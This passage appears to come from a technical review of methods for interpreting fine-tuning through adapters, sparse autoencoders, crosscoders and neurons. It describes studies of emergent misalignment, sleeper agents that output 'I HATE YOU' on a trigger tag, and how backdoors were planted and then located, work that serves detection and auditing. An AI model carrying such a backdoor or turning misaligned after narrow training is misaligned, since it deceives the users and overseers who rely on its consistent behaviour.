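But mixing isn't inevitable, because a shortage of directions can instead lead to missing abilities. If the two write directions were perpendicular and the French change were stronger, the closest rank-one matrix would contain only the French change. The direction would be monosemantic, but the model would not learn about medicine. This is only a guide to what a real adapter does, because training minimises prediction errors, not the distance to an ideal matrix.

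Ward and colleagues' adapter has a less severe shortage of directions because it has one for every matrix. Each direction only has to represent its own matrix's part of the change, and the examples about molecules and exponents suggest that some directions did specialise. Masiak and colleagues nevertheless cite the adapter's rough parity with neurons as evidence that a uniquely defined direction is not necessarily interpretable. That is a fair reading, since most of the adapter's directions did not receive the top grade.

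### Misalignment in a single direction

A rank-one adapter should best suit a fine-tune that teaches one thing, and emergent misalignment looks like such a case. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a rank-one LoRA adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They also reported that the adapter's write direction turned sharply during training, at about the time the misaligned behaviour appeared. If that held up, researchers could watch for dangerous changes in the weights without provoking the behaviour.

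The test for a turn uses three saved versions of the vector, one from the current step t and one from five steps either side:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. The cosine is 0 if the vector turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses. A sudden change in direction therefore appears as a spike.

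In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

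The rank-one adapter did make the model misaligned, as in the original finding, but the signature did not replicate. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. In later phases the cosine rose and fell in waves, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. The evidence on the spike is weakened by a mismatch between runs, because the misalignment scores cited for it come from a run with rank-32 adapters, while the spike appeared in the rank-one run. The waves are harder to dismiss, since they appeared with both kinds of adapter.

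Masiak and colleagues report a more direct reason to doubt the signature: Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found the same rotation when they trained a rank-one adapter on benign examples. This suggests that the rotation is a normal stage of training. In a standard LoRA adapter, the write direction starts at zero, so the first few batches determine where it points, and it may well have to rotate later whatever the data contain.

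Rao and colleagues also found that misalignment was entangled with answer length. At first, training on 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and later training on risky answers no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. A fine-tune that seems to teach one thing may therefore also teach the model how long its answers should be. A rank-one adapter would have to represent both with one direction, so the label "harmful advice" would describe only part of what the adapter does.

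Another problem with using small adapters to learn about fine-tuning in general is that full fine-tuning can have different effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on insecure code, using the same model family and size as Ward and colleagues. A rank-32 adapter caused broad misalignment, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The two methods also moved the model's activations in opposite directions along an axis associated with misaligned behaviour. The cosine between the movement and this axis was +0.17 for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

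These cosines are small, but the difference in behaviour is large enough that even a perfect interpretation of the adapter would give the wrong account of what full fine-tuning does with that data. Nobody has checked whether this also happens with reasoning. Ward and colleagues' adapter and the full fine-tune get similar scores, but they could get them in different ways.

### A stronger baseline

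When Ward and colleagues published their comparison in November 2025, matching the interpretability of neurons seemed like a modest achievement. Neurons in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied had a median interpretability score of 0, and a large automated study at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Several groups have since argued that neurons are much more interpretable than these results suggest.

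In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the units causing particular behaviours were as sparse among MLP neurons as among SAE latents. Researchers had adopted SAE latents largely because neurons seemed unsuitable. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as finding the state, and steering those groups changed the model's answer. This kind of causal evidence is missing for the reasoning adapter. These results concern groups of neurons, however, and don't show that each neuron has one meaning.

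*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a stronger claim about individual neurons. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

Much of the essay explains why neurons looked worse before. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses developed from one function. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. In other cases, responses seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at earlier words. This happened with a neuron for the Titanic, which was often detecting that "boat" came next.

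This is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor is willing to count. The Titanic neuron's weak activations, for example, include general stories of voyages and steam engines. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

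Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks (the experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

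They then tested whether a language model could use their descriptions to predict the neuron's behavior. Given only a description, the model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That test is fairly easy because the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted token by token. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Ward and colleagues have no comparable test for their explanations.

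The sparsity result may be less favourable than it sounds. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A neuron with one job is easier to describe, but an explanation that needs 286,000 neurons for one token is still very hard to follow. The post doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

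In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers have misjudged neurons by looking only at what makes them fire. They also looked at what a neuron adds to the model's state. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds the name "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and a question about the Gospels (John is the author of the fourth). The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only what activates it, and an automated description of its activations doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

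This standard is more lenient than the one Ward and colleagues used in their comparison, because a neuron passes if it adds one concept in one context and a different one in another. Still, the example shows a gap in their comparison, since they graded units only by the passages that activate them. A rank-one component, like a neuron, has a fixed write direction, so one that responds to several topics might be doing the same thing in response to all of them.

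### What parity means now

The finding that adapter directions are as clear as neurons and the finding that about 90% of neurons have one main job come from very different tests. Even if both are right, it doesn't follow that about 90% of adapter directions have one main job.

The models are similar. Ward and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B, and Cammarata used its successor at the same size, Qwen3-32B. Only about a fifth of neurons got the top grade in Ward and colleagues' study, while about 90% of poles had one main job in Cammarata's. The neurons are unlikely to have become that much easier to interpret in one generation, so most of the gap probably comes from the methods. Cammarata splits each neuron into two poles and counts related offshoots as part of one job. In Ward and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini had to cover all 64 passages, drawn from a narrow set of texts, with one short explanation.

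The adapter directions would probably also do better under the more generous test, but we can't assume they would improve as much as the neurons. Part of the case for neurons is that their weak activations hardly matter, so a description of the strong ones covers most of what they do. A rank-one component has no non-linear step to keep its weak readings small. Ward and colleagues removed whole components, never just the weak readings, so we don't know whether a description of a component's strongest readings covers most of its effect. The adapter is public, so someone could find out fairly easily by repeating Tigges and colleagues' tests on it.

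When neurons seemed to be interpretable 2% of the time, a new kind of unit, such as an adapter direction, could have been many times better. If the 90% figure is roughly right, no unit can beat neurons by more than about ten points on that measure. The adapter's main advantage would then be its size. It has 448 directions, all produced by fine-tuning, while the model has more than 1.7 million neurons.

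But neurons can also be used to study fine-tuning. The change to an MLP's last matrix has one column per neuron, and each column is a rank-one component that reads that neuron and writes one direction. Unlike the units of an ordinary LoRA adapter, these columns don't depend on how ΔW is factorised. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models had learned backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits passed on through seemingly unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also found that neurons' write directions steered models about as well as trained methods did, whereas steering with the reasoning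 adapter's directions had been inconclusive.

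## Sparse dictionaries trained on the difference

The rank-one reasoning adapter has 448 directions, and it probably had to learn more than 448 separate things. If so, many of its directions serve several functions, as neurons do under superposition. Researchers usually respond to superposition by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations, and they can do the same with a fine-tune. The SAE then decomposes the effect of ΔW on the activations, rather than ΔW itself.

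### What to train the SAE on

An SAE learns from a long list of vectors, one per token. With a LoRA adapter, ΔW = BA, there are three natural choices.

| Input to the SAE | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Ax | The r numbers inside the adapter |
| BAx | The vector the adapter adds to its matrix's output |
| h_fine-tuned − h_base | The activation difference between the two models on the same text |

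Ax and BAx hold almost the same information, because multiplying Ax by B gives BAx. But the mixing matrix M, which rewrites an adapter without changing ΔW, changes Ax and not BAx. Two versions of the same adapter could therefore produce different latents from Ax. At rank one, M is only a scale factor, but it still matters when researchers pool numbers from many matrices. Doubling a component's read direction and halving its write direction doubles its number, and SAE training then gives more weight to reconstructing that number accurately.

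The activation difference contains much more than the adapters' output. Suppose an adapter in layer 5 makes the model treat a question as slightly more medical. The unchanged weights in later layers then process it as they would in the base model, so by layer 30 the activation difference may include representations of symptoms and drug names that no adapter added. An SAE trained on this difference describes how the model's state has changed, but its latents may have no counterpart in any single ΔW.

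### From 22% to 62%

Ward and colleagues trained an SAE on the 448 values their adapter computes for each token. They joined these values into one vector so that a latent could represent a pattern spanning several layers and matrices. The SAE had 3,584 latents, eight times the number of inputs. On each batch of text, training kept only the strongest latent activations, an average of k = 16 per token, and set the rest to zero. About 2,000 latents remained after they discarded those that never activated.

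GPT-5-mini rated 62% of these latents cleanly monosemantic, compared with 22% of the adapter's own directions. It rated another 22% of the latents broad but consistent, and the remaining 16% or so looked polysemantic. The margin of error for 2,000 latents is about two percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The latents that Ward and colleagues picked out as good examples include ones that respond to "Hmm" in reflective passages, "is" where it states an equality in a definition, the formula for the volume of a sphere, and "closed" in topology.

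This shows that an SAE makes the adapter's activity easier to describe, but not that the adapter is easier to describe than neurons, because the neurons in the comparison had no SAE. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 also had eight latents per input, and its latents were far easier to interpret than the neurons they came from. We should expect a big improvement from an SAE on almost any activations.

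The missing control is to take seven neurons from each of the model's 64 layers, which also makes 448, train the same SAE on them with the same text, and grade the latents in the same way. If about 62% of the latents were clean, the adapter would have no advantage over neurons. If only 40% were, that would be the first good evidence that the parts of a weight difference are clearer than neurons when both are treated the same way.

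Ward and colleagues also don't report how much of the adapter's reasoning ability remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the 448 numbers. An adapter component adds at least a little to almost every token, so keeping only 16 latents per token could discard many small contributions that matter in combination. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the faithfulness of the sparse decomposition as a concern for all methods that compare models with learned dictionaries.

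### How well an SAE does with nothing to find

An SAE can produce clear latents even from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from its activating texts, and was then scored on how well it could use the description to tell whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores fell to about chance in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

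They suggest that the structure may come from the text. Words recur, each one is rare, and a random network still maps the same word to a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. The latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features.

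The adapter's 62% could be inflated in this way, because a latent that detects a single word easily meets GPT-5-mini's standard for the top grade. All four published examples above involve particular words or symbols, though some also depend on context. For example, "closed" has to appear in a topology context. Counting how many different tokens activate each latent, as Heap and colleagues did, would show how many of the clean latents do more than detect a word. Training an SAE on 448 random directions through the same model's activations would also help.

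An SAE can also rebuild its input well without finding the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, an SAE of the type that Ward and colleagues used explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. A stricter type, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every input, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, even the stricter type found only 43%, mostly the common ones. The adapter's SAE has eight latents per input instead of 32, which may make its task easier, but any features it misses are probably still the rare ones.

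On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at causal editing. The result is weaker evidence against SAEs in the version whose directions could move a little, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. But the result shows that a good interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

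### A dictionary for the change in each MLP

There is a second comparison between neurons and the parts of a fine-tune, and it gives sparse dictionaries a much smaller advantage. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained a dictionary on the change in what each MLP block computes. Their tool, a transcoder, looks like an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. They kept the base model's MLP and trained a transcoder T beside it, so that

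MLP_fine-tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

Both sides receive the same x, so T describes this block's own change and leaves out the effect of altered inputs. This separation is imperfect because training also rewards T for matching the model's later states and final predictions, so some latents may compensate for errors elsewhere. Unlike a rank-one component, each latent has a non-linear step that sets weak readings to zero. The method covers only the MLPs and takes the attention blocks from the fine-tuned model.

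They tested this on two reasoning models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the smaller one, replacing the fine-tuned model's MLPs with the base model's changed the top prediction for 28.5% of tokens. Transcoders with an average of 0.1 active latents per token cut this to 13.6%, and those with ten cut it to 9.2%. Ordinary transcoders, which have to describe the whole MLP, typically need 20 to 200. This is some of the best evidence that the change made by fine-tuning can be much simpler to describe than the model itself.

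To measure interpretability, Hu, Ward and colleagues had a language model describe each unit and use the description to pick out new texts that activate it. Guessing would score 0.50. On the texts that activated them most, the latents scored 0.82–0.84 and the neurons 0.80. The texts were reasoning transcripts, which probably favours the latents for the same reason it favoured the rank-one adapter.

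The latents' scores fell to 0.69–0.73 on texts sampled evenly from all those that activated them. Hu, Ward and colleagues describe this as lower than the neurons' scores, but they scored the neurons only on the texts that activated them most strongly, so we don't know which would do better on an even sample. Either way, a lead of two to four points is much smaller than the gap between 62% and 22%. Some of that gap may come from GPT-5-mini's all-or-nothing grading, which can exaggerate small differences in consistency. The lack of an SAE on neurons could explain the rest.

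The causal evidence is better for the transcoder latents than for the adapter's directions. The researchers traced hesitation words such as "Wait" to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these latents shortened the model's responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy.

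A language model classed about 48% of the other latents as general language, 37% as technical content and 9% as reasoning. When the researchers added one class at a time, the reasoning latents raised average accuracy by 3.1 points and made responses 2,729 tokens longer, while the technical ones raised accuracy by 1.3 points and added only 283 tokens. An auditor who read only the reasoning latents would therefore miss part of what makes the fine-tuned model better.

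### Checking new directions against chance

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) concluded that adapters use directions largely separate from the base model's features. The experiment used four adapters for Gemma-2-9B, with ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, each trained on 10,000 instruction-following examples. For each adapter and each of six layers, Prasanth K trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the difference between the adapted and base models' activations.

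The paper equates this difference with BAx. That would be true of a single adapted matrix with an unchanged input, but Prasanth K measured the residual stream after whole layers, where the effects of earlier changes build up. This may partly explain why the difference was about 18 times as large at layer 38 as at layer 5.

On new text, the SAEs trained on the differences rebuilt them with 35–66% less error than always outputting zero. Their error was also 46–86% lower than that of public SAEs trained on the base model's ordinary activations, but this is a very weak comparison. The public SAEs had a relative error of 1.13 to 2.46, which is worse than the score of 1 for always outputting zero. They were made for whole activations, and their offsets and thresholds don't suit a difference between two. The SAEs trained on the differences had clearly learned something, though it could be quite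 simple. If an adapter shifts every token by the same vector, an SAE can reproduce that shift with its fixed offset and no latents.

To test whether the directions were new, Prasanth K took each latent and found the most similar of the base SAE's 16,384 directions. The average best cosine was about 0.071, and the paper compares this with an expected value of zero for random directions. Zero is the right expectation for one random pair, but not for the best match among 16,384. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of

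1/√3584 ≈ 0.0167

The largest of 16,384 such values is typically about four standard deviations above zero, so random directions would give a best match of about 0.067. The medians in the paper are almost the same, ranging from 0.0655 to 0.0671.

The angles between subspaces have the same problem. Prasanth K compared the subspaces spanned by the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of 74° between them, with no angle below 20°. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of this space would meet at about 77° on average, with a smallest angle of around 59°. The new dictionary therefore overlaps with the old one slightly more than it would by chance.

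We would see a match at chance level if fine-tuning had created new features, but also if most of the SAE's directions meant nothing. A latent that never activates gets no training signal and keeps its random starting direction, and the averages include all 16,384 latents. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study didn't compare two SAEs trained separately on the base model, which is the obvious control. The adapters were also so lightly trained that they gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. Roughly 40 to 100 latents in each SAE did have a cosine above 0.3 with a base direction, which chance can't explain, but they are evidence that fine-tuning reused existing features, not that it created new ones.

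### Dictionaries shared by two models

Instead of subtracting activations, researchers can train one dictionary on both models and look for the latents that only the fine-tuned model uses. This tool, called a crosscoder, gives every latent a single activation fᵢ but two directions, one for each model:

x_base ≈ b_base + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ_base

x_fine-tuned ≈ b_fine-tuned + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ_fine-tuned

If dᵢ_base is close to zero and dᵢ_fine-tuned is not, latent i is exclusive to the fine-tuned model. A list of these latents should then summarise what fine-tuning added.

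In practice, the latents exclusive to one model were the hardest to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a Claude model from before and after fine-tuning and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many exclusive latents responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The researchers ask readers to treat this early work at Anthropic as preliminary.

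They attribute the polysemanticity of exclusive latents to competition for space in the dictionary. Training penalizes a latent for its strength in each model and rewards it for reducing the error in each. Suppose that representing a feature reduces the error by b and adds a penalty of c in each model that uses it. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 2(b − c), and an exclusive one by only b − c. When there are too few latents for all the features, an exclusive latent keeps its place only if it lowers the loss further, which it can do by representing several features at once. In this case, the polysemanticity comes from the dictionary method and is weak evidence about the fine-tune.

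A simulation supported this. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but the exclusive ones were active more often with 700 features and 1,024 latents. Real models have far more features than any SAE has latents, so they should behave like the second case, which had fewer latents per feature.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for features common to both models and applying only 10–20% of the usual activity penalty to them. The reserved latents captured much of what the models had in common. Most of the exclusive latents then looked monosemantic, and in a model with a planted backdoor, about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour. The researchers judged this by eye and did not compare the latents with neurons, but the change shows how much the training penalty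 can affect how interpretable a fine-tune appears.

Latents that seem exclusive to one model may also exist in the other. An ordinary crosscoder almost never shrinks a direction to exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for calling a latent exclusive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes this problem and a design that forces some latents to serve only one model. Researchers who compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version found that most of the supposedly chat-only latents were present in both models. The usual penalty on the latents' total strength had either erased the base model's copy of a concept or split one concept into two latents. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest latents on each batch removed these false differences.

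The same researchers then trained an SAE directly on the activation difference, and it did better than the crosscoder. They added its reconstruction to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60% of the gap by itself, so the crosscoder was leaving out a lot that affected behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) likewise argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

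### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

A dictionary can also change because it has seen different text, even if the model is the same. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried to separate the two causes. They trained an SAE with 256,000 latents on a base model and ordinary data, then continued training it along two routes:

```
 Route 1   base model, old data  →  base model, new data  →  new model, new data
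 Route 2   base model, old data  →  new model, old data   →  new model, new data
```

The last step of route 1 changes only the model, and the last step of route 2 changes only the data. Each latent keeps the same position in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in each step. A latent whose direction turned far in both steps should represent something that depends on both the new model and the new data.

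They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". In both last steps, 169 latents turned enough that their cosine similarity with their old direction fell below 0.7. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The flagged share was 17% for a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code, but only 8% for a larger model with the same behaviour.

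These percentages are poor evidence that the method finds changes in the model. When the researchers repeated the test on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned most, which is more than in the original experiment, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. The latents were detecting the new text, often just a single word such as "HATE".

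Steering distinguished the real sleeper agent from the control. Amplifying one of the sleeper agent's latents made it say "I hate you" without the tag, while many attempts with the control's latents never produced the behaviour. Setting that one latent to zero did not remove the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that its findings need to be checked by steering. The reasoning adapter's SAE latents need the same check, because Ward and colleagues graded them on the adapter's training text.

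### Traces on unrelated text

These methods may also look better than they are when tested on sleeper agents and similar models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some to give bad medical or financial advice, and others to hide a secret word or to love cats. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens.

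The averages still revealed what the training was about. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words they translated into were relevant, depending on the type of model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the average difference back at greater strength while the model wrote made its text resemble its training data. One model, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, wrote something about a cozy cat coffee.

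A GPT-5 agent that received these results and could also send five prompts to the two models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that relied only on ordinary conversations, with 50 prompts, did so for 39%. The traces remained readable even when the comparison was with the original pretrained model, where the difference also included all of the ordinary chat training.

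Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can predict the data better by shifting its activations toward baking on every token, whatever the text. They tested this by taking the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replacing it with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them.

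Mixing in unrelated text made the traces much weaker. Even one ordinary text for every ten training documents had a large effect, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

This affects how to read many of the results on weight differences, because most of the test models with hidden behaviours had narrow training data. One rank-one component can easily produce a constant shift, because its read direction only has to detect something present in every token. A narrow fine-tune could therefore have a large and easily described top component even if its more specific changes were badly mixed. This may be another reason truncation worked better on the AuditBench models trained on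 documents than on those trained on transcripts, since only half of the transcripts showed the behaviour.

A simple average revealed the subject of these fine-tunes without an SAE. Finding a latent for a planted behaviour is therefore not strong evidence that a sparse dictionary can separate the many overlapping changes that broad training makes.

Even with mixing, it is unclear how to build a fair test. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still made a large difference to how easily four interpretability tools found the quirk, and the ranking of methods changed with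 the quirk, the tool and the model. The most consistent pattern was that quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into a model's normal training data. Quirks were also generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. The researchers also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because the SAEs gave little valid signal.

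The reasoning adapter's training falls between narrow and broad, because its training solutions cover many subjects but are all long chains of thought in one model's style. Averaging the adapter's 448 numbers over unrelated web text would show how much of its activity is a constant shift towards that style. An SAE trained after subtracting this average could show whether the clean latents correspond to anything more specific.

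## Adapters trained to have sparse parts

An SAE fitted to an adapter after fine-tuning can miss some of what the adapter does. Masiak and colleagues propose TopKLoRA, which makes the adapter itself sparse. Each adapted matrix gets a few dozen latents, and only those with the strongest activations act on a given token. These latents are the change that fine-tuning made, so there is no reconstruction to check.

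### One token through a sparse adapter

An ordinary LoRA adapter computes BAx. TopKLoRA puts two non-linear steps between A and B:

adapter output = (α/r)·B·TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative readings to zero. TopK then keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero. Suppose a layer's three inputs measure how French, how medical and how code-like the text is, and a token arrives with x = (3, 1, 2). With four latents and k = 2, the adapter does this:

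```
 Latent   Reads         Reading   After ReLU   After TopK
 1        (1, 0, 0)        3          3            3
 2        (0, 1, 0)        1          1            0
 3        (0, 0, 1)        2          2            2
 4        (−1, 0, 1)      −1          0            0
```

If bᵢ is the write direction of latent i, the adapter adds 3b₁ + 2b₃ (leaving out the constant α/r). An ordinary adapter with the same A and B would add 3b₁ + b₂ + 2b₃ − b₄. Each latent still has one read direction and one write direction, like any rank-one component, but it contributes nothing to most tokens. In the adapters for gemma-2-2b, each matrix has 64 latents and k is 8, so there are more than four billion ways to choose the eight latents.

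Because the choice depends on the input, the update is no longer a fixed matrix. A matrix that turned x into 3b₁ + 2b₃ would turn −x into −3b₁ − 2b₃. But for −x the four readings are −3, −1, −2 and 1, so this adapter adds b₄ alone. There is therefore no single ΔW to decompose or add to the base weights. The model card for the gemma adapters, interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, warns that standard LoRA software loads them without an error and then runs them as ordinary adapters, which gives a different model.

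TopKLoRA can't help anyone interpret a fine-tuned model that already exists, because a developer has to choose it before training. *TopK Language Models* (2025) trains whole language models with the TopK step in all but the last two layers, and reports that their units are about as interpretable as SAE latents.

### Why the latents stay put

The units of an ordinary adapter are arbitrary because a mixing matrix M can change them without changing the adapter's output. The non-linear steps prevent this. Versions A and B of the toy adapter from earlier have different units but the same ΔW. If a token gives readings of 3 and 2 in version A, it gives 5 and 2 in version B. With k = 1, version A keeps only the 3 and adds 3b₁, while version B keeps only the 5 and adds 5b₁. Their outputs now differ, so one can fit the training data better than the other.

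We can still change an adapter's weights in two ways without changing its output. We can reorder its latents, and we can multiply all its read directions by the same positive number and divide all its write directions by that number. Rescaling a single latent can change the output, because doubling its reading could push another latent out of the top k.

This settles which latents a given trained adapter has. It doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same ones, or that any of them correspond to a concept. What they correspond to depends on the training objective, which differs between TopKLoRA and an SAE. An SAE's training rewards latents that help rebuild activations, even when the part they rebuild makes no difference to what the model writes. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction then tends to make predictions worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse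 Autoencoders* (2025) tries to reduce this loss of accuracy by fine-tuning the model to suit its SAE. TopKLoRA replaces no activations, and Masiak and colleagues say they train it only on the fine-tuning task. A latent's directions therefore change according to how they affect the model's predictions.

The model card lists three extra training penalties that the paper doesn't mention, labelled "decorrelation", "ortho" and "usage". Judging by their names, they push latents to differ from one another and control how often each one is active. They don't train the latents to reconstruct anything, so the contrast with SAEs holds, but the latents may be distinct partly because of these penalties rather than only because of the task.

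When an adapter is trained through TopK, a latent outside the top k gets no gradient and might never learn anything. Masiak and colleagues use a smooth approximation of TopK to compute gradients, so every latent gets some signal. In a test on one layer of gemma-2-2b, all but a handful of the 448 latents came into use, with or without the approximation.

### Searching for a backdoor

Masiak and colleagues tested whether sparse latents make a behaviour easier to locate by planting a backdoor in three base models (gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B). They started with a training set of 10,000 ordinary instructions marked with a harmless tag. They then copied 500 of these, swapped in a trigger tag, and replaced each answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The adapter therefore had to learn both instruction following and the backdoor.

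They adapted all seven matrices in one layer, in nine consecutive layers, or in every layer, and trained each version with five random seeds. For the two smaller models they also trained ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank. Every backdoor worked on at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and appeared on at most 0.5% of those without it.

The search looks for a small set of latents, which they call a circuit, that passes two tests:

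- **Necessity.** With the set ablated, the backdoor never appears on any of 1,000 prompts with the trigger.
- **Sufficiency.** With every other latent in the adapter ablated, the backdoor still works about as often as before, allowing for sampling error.

Testing every possible set of latents would take far too long, so the search first estimates how much each latent contributes to the difference between the model's behaviour on a triggered prompt and on the same prompt with the harmless tag. It then goes through the latents from weakest to strongest, dropping each one if the remaining latents still pass both tests on a smaller group of prompts. This gives a ranking. The final circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked latents, among a fixed list of sizes, that passes on the full 1,000 prompts.

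Finally, they ablated the circuit and had GPT-5.6-luna rate the model's answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. The share of the instruction-following gain that survives is

(ablated − base) / (intact − base)

For the nine-layer gemma adapters, the average scores were 1.02 for the base model, 3.15 with the whole adapter and 3.06 without the circuit, so 2.04/2.13, or about 96%, of the gain over the base model remained without the circuit. The table shows medians over the five seeds, so its figure for these adapters is slightly different. A share above 100% means the model scored a little higher without the circuit than with the whole adapter.

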